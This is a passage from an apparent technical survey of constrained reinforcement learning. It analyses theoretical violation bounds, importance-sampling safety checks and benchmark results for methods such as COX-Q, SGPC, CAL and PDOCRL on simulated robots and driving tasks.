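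Even a strictly safe policy can exceed the cost limit in some episodes, because the constraint applies to its expected cost. The "high probability" in the theorems is the probability that the learner's estimates are good enough to keep every chosen policy's expected cost within the limit, and it doesn't account for how costs vary between episodes.

Turning the limit into a cap on the probability of entering an unsafe state helps only partly. With a cap of 5 per cent, a zero-violation algorithm may still allow an average of 50 unsafe episodes in 1,000. A cap of zero would rule them out, but it leaves no margin, and the bounds above all divide by the margin. Barrier filters can protect each trajectory, but they need a model of the system.

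Some work, such as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), constrains each step separately, so a low cost at one step can't offset an excess at another. That paper's method requires the learner to know only that a safe policy exists from the starting state, but it allows some violations during exploration. Kitamura and colleagues object that step-by-step limits can be too strict, because a drone can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not an empty battery. The objection doesn't apply to collisions, because behaving safely before a crash doesn't reduce the damage.

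### When the safe policy exists but nobody has it

OptPess-PrimalDual, the other algorithm of Liu and colleagues, needs only the expected cost of some strictly safe policy. It adjusts a multiplier, as in the loop from the first section, and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$. The algorithm deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration, and the resulting errors add up to order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. The tightening adds up to the same order, and Liu and colleagues choose its size so that the two cancel, which leaves a bound on the total violation that does not grow with $K$.

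Their total lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so the warehouse robot's endless cycle between its two routes would add nothing to it.

The fixed bound is also very large, because the proof allows for large violations until the tightening has dropped to half the margin. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a margin of 4, that takes more than 10 billion episodes on the paper's schedule. An engineer would presumably choose a faster schedule and give up the guarantee.

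Müller and colleagues count only the excess in unsafe episodes. To damp the usual oscillation, they add two terms to the Lagrangian, one that rewards random policies and one that discourages large multipliers. Both the lost reward and the total excess then grow at most as $K^{0.93}$, so the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any given amount goes to zero, which the ordinary multiplier method doesn't ensure. The guaranteed rate is very slow, and halving the bound on the average excess takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. The step size and the cap on the multiplier in their theorem both depend on the margin, although they describe their algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the problem.

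*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs via Decaying Safety* (2026) combines this stricter way of counting with a gradually shrinking tightening. For long enough runs, the total excess stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, while the lost reward grows at most as $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ episodes. This is a large improvement in safety, but learning is slow. Halving the bound on average lost reward takes 64 times as many episodes.

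### Checking a candidate on old data

OptPess-LP certifies policies with a table of estimates for the whole environment. If the learner can't build such a table, it may still be able to check one candidate policy at a time against recorded runs and use the safe policy whenever the check fails.

The standard tool for this is importance sampling, which reweights recorded runs to show what another policy would have done. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Dividing the run's probability under the candidate $\pi$ by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ cancels the unknown transitions and leaves

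$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The average of $w$ times the recorded cost is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected cost if the behaviour policy gives positive probability to every action the candidate might take. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025) state this classic condition in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*. They use a refinement that weights each step's outcome only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't have affected it.

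To check a candidate policy before deployment, the learner estimates its cost from old data, adds a confidence margin to get an upper bound, and runs the policy only if the bound is within the limit. The confidence level has to cover every check the learner will ever make, because if it tests 100 unsafe candidates and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about five will pass.

Long episodes make the upper bound much too loose. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the candidate policy chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. The ratio is 1.8 for the candidate's preferred action and 0.2 for the other. A ten-step episode containing only preferred actions has a weight of $1.8^{10}\approx 357$, while a typical one, with five of each action, has a weight of 0.006.

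| Steps | Largest weight | Chance of recording such a run | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 in 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 19 | 1 in 32 | 12 |
| 10 | 357 | 1 in 1,024 | 141 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 19,800 |

The last column shows roughly how many times more runs the estimate needs than if the candidate policy had collected the data. Suppose every run has a cost of 3 under either policy and the limit is 5. With 10,000 runs, a 95 per cent upper bound based on the normal distribution is about 3.6 for ten steps, so the candidate passes, but about 9.9 for twenty steps, so it fails.

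Wrongly judging a policy safe is more worrying than a false alarm like this, which only reduces reward. If harm occurs only when all ten actions in a run are the preferred ones, the candidate causes it in 35 per cent of runs, but a log of 1,000 runs has a 38 per cent chance of containing no harmful run. In that case, the estimated cost and its estimated standard error are both zero. A valid confidence bound has to allow for large weights that haven't appeared in the data.

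### Conservative exploration

In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) present a learning algorithm called COPTIMIST. It picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward, tests it on data from all earlier policies, and uses the baseline instead if the policy fails the test.

To control the weights, the algorithm divides by the average probability of a run under all the policies that contributed data. If the candidate collected a tenth of the runs, no weight can exceed 10, and data from similar policies also help limit the weights. COPTIMIST also caps the largest weights, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate. When rewards are non-negative, the cap can only lower the estimated reward, which is a cautious error, but the same cap applied to costs could make a policy look safer than it is. In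 the ten-step example, capping the weights at 50 would reduce the expected estimate of harm from 35 to 5 per cent, and the confidence allowance would have to make up the difference.

COPTIMIST's condition concerns reward, and it applies to the running total:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}J_r(\pi_l)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,J_r(\pi_b).$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the share of its reward that the learner may give up. Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the learner has earned 12 in each of 100 episodes. It could then earn nothing for the next 33 episodes without breaking the condition. This suits an advertiser who cares about revenue over the year. For a safety limit, the check should apply to each candidate's own cost, so that good earlier episodes can't offset a dangerous one.

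Under their assumptions, Daoudi and colleagues prove that the condition holds throughout learning with high probability, and that the extra regret from falling back on the baseline grows only logarithmically. They assume, among other things, that all the policies considered overlap enough for the weights to be useful. In their test on a simulated car climbing a hill, the theoretical allowances were too wide, so the researchers capped them. The condition still held in the test, but the theorem doesn't apply to the capped allowances.

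For larger problems, they replace importance sampling with fitted Q evaluation, which avoids the product of ratios. The allowance comes from disagreement between estimates trained on different samples of the data. With neural networks, the estimates were still too high, and the agents fully met the condition only after an additional tightening.

The learner can also get stuck on the fallback. If the safe policy always takes the same action in each state, the check on any other action keeps failing, so the safe policy runs forever. The learner has to use some of the safety margin to try other actions, as MA-OPS does with its coin toss.

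### Assessing a dangerous policy from safe runs

Sometimes the engineer only wants to know how dangerous a given policy is, without running it where it could do harm. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023), in *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, define the danger of a state as the probability that the system reaches a forbidden state before it reaches its goal. They assume that the engineer knows a set of "proxy" states that the system must pass through before it can reach a forbidden one, and a safe policy for those proxy states. The safe policy takes over in the proxy states, and the policy under test runs everywhere else.

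The learner updates its estimate $D(s)$ of the danger after every step. In a proxy state, where the safe policy $\pi_S$ chose the action, the update is

$$D(s)\leftarrow D(s)+\eta\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_S(a\mid s)}\,\big[c+D(s')-D(s)\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the next state is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. Because the estimate for the next state stands in for the rest of the run, each update needs only one ratio instead of a product over the whole episode.

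In the 12-state example, the policy under test chooses between two actions with equal probability. In proxy states, the safe policy takes the risky action 4 per cent of the time, so records of that action have a ratio of 12.5 and records of the other action have a ratio of 0.52. The safe policy must sometimes take the risky action, because otherwise the learner would have no data on it. "Without safety violation" here means that the probability of reaching a forbidden state is at most 10 per cent, which allows an average of up to 100 such events in 1,000 runs.

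The 10 per cent has to cover the whole run, including repeated visits to proxy states. If each visit carried a 4 per cent risk and the policy under test led to three visits, the total risk would be 11.5 per cent. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true danger, but they give no confidence bound for a finite number of runs. An engineer would have to add one to use the result as a pre-deployment check.

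Chen and colleagues look for the data-collecting policy that gives the most precise estimate of the target policy's reward, subject to a limit on the data-collecting policy's expected cost. They set this limit as a multiple of the target policy's expected cost because there may be no policy that meets a fixed limit. At the strictest setting, the data-collecting policy is at least as safe as the target policy, but it may still be unsafe if the target policy is.

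Using the same idea to estimate cost conflicts with limiting the cost of data collection. If the target policy plays A 20 per cent of the time in the two-action problem, the most precise way to measure its expected cost is to play A every time and give each record a weight of 0.2. This estimate has no variance, but collecting the data incurs five times the target policy's expected cost. If the data collector may not exceed the target policy's expected cost, it can play A at most 20 per cent of the time, and no policy it can use gives a more precise estimate than the target policy itself.

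## How well do the methods do in tests?

The neural-network methods in the last few sections have few guarantees that apply to the networks people train in practice, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. Most of these experiments use simulated robots or cars.

### The tasks

Most of the online tests use Safety-Gymnasium, a library of simulated robot tasks. In its velocity tasks, a legged robot earns reward for running and staying upright, and each time step above a speed threshold has a cost of 1. In its navigation tasks, a small wheeled robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push an object into place, and it incurs a cost for touching a hazard. The 1 or 2 at the end of a task's name is its difficulty level.

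In a velocity task, running faster earns more reward but eventually incurs cost, so the two objectives constantly conflict. In a navigation task, by contrast, hazards are scattered and costs are rare. Li and colleagues found that reward and cost pulled their method's exploration in conflicting directions less than 10 per cent of the time during the first 200,000 steps of navigation training, and less than 2 per cent of the time in the pushing task.

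SMARTS is a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles react to the learner. Li and colleagues use three scenarios: overtaking on a two-lane highway, an unprotected left turn at an intersection without traffic lights, and the same turn at a T-junction without traffic lights. The car earns reward for distance travelled and a bonus of 30 for reaching its goal. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side has a cost of 10 and ends the episode. They had tried giving collisions a higher cost than leaving the road, but the car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions.

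The shared resource for offline learning is DSRL, a collection of recorded datasets. It merges trajectories from several safe reinforcement learning policies trained under different cost limits. Ko and colleagues use eight of its tasks, in which a simulated ball, car, drone or ant has to run or travel in a circle.

### Two different costs

In a paper, "cost" can mean either the cost that the behaviour policy incurs while collecting data or the cost of the trained policy in separate test episodes. The two are usually close in on-policy learning but can differ widely in off-policy learning. An engineer who trains in a simulator and deploys the result cares mainly about the test cost. An engineer who trains on a real car also cares about the data-collection cost, because it includes accidents during training.

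Results in the driving tests depended heavily on the choice of method. Li and colleagues trained each method for 512,000 steps per scenario, then ran each trained policy 2,000 times from random starting states. The table gives totals across the three scenarios. CPPOPID is an on-policy method with a PID multiplier, and SACLag is SAC with an ordinary multiplier.

| Method | Collisions and road departures while collecting data | Collisions and road departures in 6,000 test runs | Test runs that timed out |
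|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

ORAC had nearly as few accidents as COX-Q in testing, but more than twice as many during training. In the overtaking scenario, it also failed to reach the goal within 60 seconds in 887 of 2,000 test runs. CAL had the fewest accidents during training, but nearly twice as many as COX-Q in testing. COX-Q has the best balance in this table, though not the best figure in every column.

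No method came close to meeting its cost limit. The limit was 0.01 per episode and an accident has a cost of 10, so a policy within the limit would have at most one accident in 1,000 runs. COX-Q had 7 accidents per 1,000 runs at the intersection, about 10 at the T-junction and about 50 when overtaking, which is unusually hard in this simulator because other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. Li and colleagues set the limit this low so that the learner would stay above it and keep using the rule that resolves conflicts between reward and cost. The experiment therefore compares how far each method reduces accidents, but it can't show whether a method stays within a limit.

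Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario because training took so long. At the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and ORAC had 18. Two equally safe policies would differ by at least that much about a third of the time, even without variation between training runs. The differences from SACLag and CPPOPID are much larger than this sampling error, although a single training run can still give a lucky result. Li and colleagues also rebuilt ORAC with COX-Q's critics for this test, because the original code was unavailable and their own implementation was unstable on these tasks. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the exploration rule, but it is weaker evidence about ORAC as published.

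The accident counts from training also need careful interpretation, because an accident ends the episode. A car that crashes early starts again sooner and has more chances to crash within the same number of steps.

### COX-Q with speed limits and obstacles

The other COX-Q experiments are better evidence about training because they use ten random seeds per method, but Li and colleagues report the results mainly as curves. They give the cost limit for the velocity tasks as 5 per 1,000 steps in the main text but as 25 in the appendix and the list of settings. This discrepancy matters when comparing the results with those of other papers, many of which use 25.

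The tests used four robots: the one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, the ant and a humanoid. COX-Q's data-collection cost stayed near or below the limit, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. Each of the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. The humanoid test was a poor measure of safety because none of the competing policies learned to run fast enough to reach the speed threshold, so their costs were near zero.

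COX-Q combines a new exploration rule with new critics, so Li and colleagues also tested the critics alone. Returns were still higher than those of the competing methods, which suggests that the critics account for most of the gain in reward. In the velocity tasks, adding either ORAC's exploration or COX-Q's raised the data-collection cost, but COX-Q's rule kept it within the limit.

The navigation tests cover five tasks with a cost limit of 10 per 400 steps. COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods, with the clearest advantage in the two car-and-button tasks and the pushing task. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit, after the early excess described in the section on replay. Conflicts were rare, which helps to explain why the exploration rule made little difference here.

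Wu and colleagues had earlier tested CAL on both families of tasks with six seeds. They also reported the two costs separately, dividing the training episodes into successive quarters and plotting the spread of costs in each. CAL learned from fewer samples than the other off-policy methods and had fewer violations during training. In two of the harder navigation tasks, the policy never settled within the cost limit without CAL's allowance for uncertainty in the cost estimate.

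The CAL and COX-Q papers measure cost differently in the velocity tasks, so CAL's scores on those tasks in the two papers are for different problems, even when the robot is the same.

### SGPC against its own starting points

Liu and colleagues report the most complete results for SGPC, their method of pulling the policy towards nearby safer actions. They added it to SAC and TD3 with ordinary multipliers without changing the networks or other training settings, so the difference between the versions with and without SGPC is its effect. They ran each method with five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps. The table gives average reward and average test cost for four of the eight tasks. All methods were trained for one million steps on the first three tasks and three million on the last. CPO and CUP are on-policy methods that limit how much each update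 can change the policy.

| Method | Ant: reward / cost | Hopper: reward / cost | Walker: reward / cost | PointGoal1: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, multiplier only | 1,331 / 22.1 | 932 / 17.1 | 921 / 27.1 | 20.6 / 21.3 |
| SAC with SGPC | 2,886 / 7.0 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| TD3, multiplier only | 2,540 / 20.0 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 23.5 / 24.1 |
| TD3 with SGPC | 2,201 / 5.0 | 827 / 0.7 | 2,851 / 11.7 | 23.3 / 9.6 |
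| CPO | 2,369 / 35.2 | 1,105 / 61.1 | 1,520 / 44.9 | 7.1 / 19.4 |
| CUP | 2,164 / 51.5 | 1,386 / 10.9 | 2,136 / 119.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 |

The average test cost exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks with plain SAC and on three with plain TD3. With SGPC, neither algorithm exceeded the limit on any task. With PID multipliers, SAC still exceeded it on three tasks and TD3 on two.

The effect on reward depends on the underlying algorithm. SGPC raised SAC's reward on five of the eight tasks, and tripled it on the walker. It lowered TD3's reward on seven of the eight, though the loss was small on the navigation tasks. With TD3, SGPC therefore seems to trade some reward for safety rather than improve both.

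When Liu and colleagues set the cost limit to 5, SGPC kept the average cost below it on all four tasks they tried. On the ant task, SAC with SGPC got a reward of 2,829, nearly as high as the 2,886 it got under a limit of 25. Plain TD3 averaged a cost of 390 on the hopper task.

That last figure is also a reason to be wary of results from only five seeds. Plain TD3's average cost on the hopper was 73 with a limit of 25, 7 with a limit of 15 and 390 with a limit of 5. There is no obvious reason why a limit of 15 should be so much easier to meet than the other two, and a few very bad runs would explain the pattern better.

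The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, gives a clearer example. Plain SAC had an average cost of 195 with a standard deviation of 389. These figures are almost exactly what would result if four of the five trained policies had no cost and the fifth broke the speed limit on about 976 of every 1,000 steps, in which case the average describes neither kind of policy.

SGPC's results also vary with its settings. In PointGoal1, the SAC version earned 25.6 when it considered 64 candidate actions, but only 19 to 20 when it considered 16, 256 or 1,024. The standard deviation at those three settings was about 10, which suggests that one seed in five failed to learn the task. On the hopper, considering 64 candidates instead of 16 raised the average cost from 4 to 42, well over the limit. Liu and colleagues use 16 candidates for running tasks and 64 for navigation. They report these comparisons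 on the same tasks they use to judge the method, so the headline results probably overstate its performance somewhat.

The SGPC paper reports only test costs, so these figures don't show how many violations occurred while the policies were learning.

### Fewer steps, fewer violations?

On-policy methods discard data after a few updates, so they generally need more interaction. With the same number of steps, CPO and CUP earned less than half as much as the SGPC versions in PointGoal1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may understate what on-policy methods can eventually do, because those methods' learning curves were still rising on several tasks. On the hopper, CUP already had the highest reward of the six methods in the table while staying within the limit.

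Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in navigation, where the on-policy methods stayed within the cost limit but had much lower returns. In the driving tests, the on-policy method had the most accidents during and after training.

Gao and colleagues trained MICE, an on-policy method, with more data. They used 10 million steps, six seeds and a cost limit of 25 on four navigation tasks and four velocity tasks. In the velocity tasks, MICE kept its average cost within the limit throughout training. Two competing methods designed for zero violations did too, but they earned less reward. In navigation, MICE reduced violations while matching or exceeding the other methods' returns. Adding a constant to the estimated cost instead worked less well. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so extra caution did not help when it was applied in the wrong places.

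Training a real robot for 10 million steps can do a lot of damage even if the learner meets the constraint. A learner that stays exactly at a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps accumulates a total cost of 250,000 over 10 million steps. One that runs at twice the limit but finishes in a million steps accumulates 50,000, a fifth as much, although it breaks the constraint throughout training.

Whether that makes it the safer choice depends on what the limit represents. If cost measures wear on a machine, the total is probably what matters. If the limit protects each patient in a clinical trial, treating fewer patients does not justify exposing each of them to twice the permitted risk. Off-policy methods therefore have a strong case when total cost matters and a weaker one when the limit protects individuals. A fair comparison would report the total cost each method incurs before it reaches a given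 return within the limit. Wu and colleagues come closest, since they compare sample use and the distribution of training costs.

### Scores on recorded data

An offline learner collects no data, so only its cost during testing counts. DSRL divides a policy's cost by the cost limit, so a score of 1 means the cost is exactly at the limit. It also rescales reward so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards recorded for each task.

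Ko and colleagues trained PDOCRL under cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, with three seeds each. Its average reward and average cost across the eight tasks were both 0.30. It was the only method whose average cost was below the limit on every task, but it had the lowest average reward.

The other methods had higher average rewards, but most exceeded the cost limit. CDT, a transformer that takes a desired reward and cost as inputs, averaged a reward of 0.68 at a cost of 1.04. CPQ averaged 0.33 at a cost of 1.12, and COptiDICE averaged 0.55 at 2.55. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which add a multiplier to methods that stay close to the recorded actions, averaged 0.74 at 3.11 and 0.48 at 3.80, respectively. Plain imitation of the safe trajectories did better than any of these on the combined criterion, with a reward of 0.52 at a cost of 0.82, although it did not meet the limit on every task.

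Ko and colleagues call PDOCRL competitive with strong methods. That is fair for the ball and the car, where its rewards ranged from 0.48 to 0.80. On the four drone and ant tasks, its reward was never above 0.10, and on one it was −0.26, below the lowest reward used to set the scale. Its cost on both ant tasks was zero, but a policy that barely attempts the task can easily achieve that.

A policy can break some of the limits even when its average is below 1. Suppose a method produces the same policy, with a cost of 30, under each of the three limits. Its scores are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875 even though the policy exceeded the strictest limit by 50%. Something like this probably happened with PDOCRL, whose cost in the drone-running task averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1.01. If every score had been between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about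 0.37, so some of the results must have been over the limit.

The comparison is also less direct because Ko and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the DSRL benchmark paper. PDOCRL used different seeds, a higher learning rate for the policy and, according to the appendix, 10 test episodes per trained policy instead of 20. The tested program also differs from the algorithm in the theorem, because it returns the last policy from training instead of a randomly chosen one and caps the density ratios at 10.

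A more controlled test compares PDOCRL with a variant that learns the density ratios first and extracts a policy afterwards. In the car-running task, PDOCRL had a reward of 0.80 and a cost of 0.11, while the variant had a reward of −0.59 and a cost of 4.63. This supports the paper's argument for learning the policy directly, though the variant got a higher reward on both ant tasks while staying within the cost limit.

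### Outside the simulator

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a working advertising platform, where a program bids for ad slots on behalf of businesses. The program had to maximise the advertisers' total payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. Over four weeks, the platform recorded 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers. The bidding policy could change only once a week, so each version had to be acceptable for a whole week.

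In the fourth week, CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate, but it still violated 17.3 per cent of constraints, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 per cent for the four other methods. It is common in industry to keep a policy fixed while it collects a large batch of data, but most simulated tests don't imitate this. However, missing an advertising target is a much milder failure than a collision, and the test has no moving machinery, sensor faults or people in the way.

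### Tests that nobody ran

The cost limit in all these experiments applies to an average, and none of the five papers reports what share of test episodes exceeded it. The share could be substantial. In PointGoal1, SAC with SGPC met the limit of 25 with an average cost of 12.6, but the standard deviation was 16.7, so an episode one standard deviation above the average would have a cost of 29.3.

The assumption that a strictly safe policy exists is also almost trivially true in these tasks. In a velocity task, a robot that stands still or immediately falls over incurs no cost, and in most navigation tasks staying put is safe. The safety margin is then the entire cost limit, as with the parked car discussed earlier. None of these benchmarks resembles the severe infection example, where even the safest treatment may be close to the limit.

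Changing the limit changes the margin in such tasks, so the SGPC tests with limits of 25, 15 and 5 vary the margin indirectly. Gao and colleagues ran MICE in PointGoal1 with a limit of zero, which leaves no margin, and report that the policy complied. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for problems without a margin, because a policy can comply here simply by not moving. A more informative test would keep the limit fixed and raise the cost of the safest policy towards it, for example by making every route somewhat hazardous.

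PDOCRL takes a margin as an input, and Ko and colleagues set it to 1 for every task. That is the largest possible margin on the scale of their theorem, where each step's constraint signal lies between 0 and 1. It can't be an estimate of the true margin in eight tasks under three limits, and they did not test how changing it affects the results.

None of the online experiments starts the learner from a known safe policy, so they can't show how much the quality of the starting policy matters. The closest evidence is the earlier result of Lee and colleagues, in which most offline methods became unsafe once the cost of the policy that generated the data was slightly over the limit.
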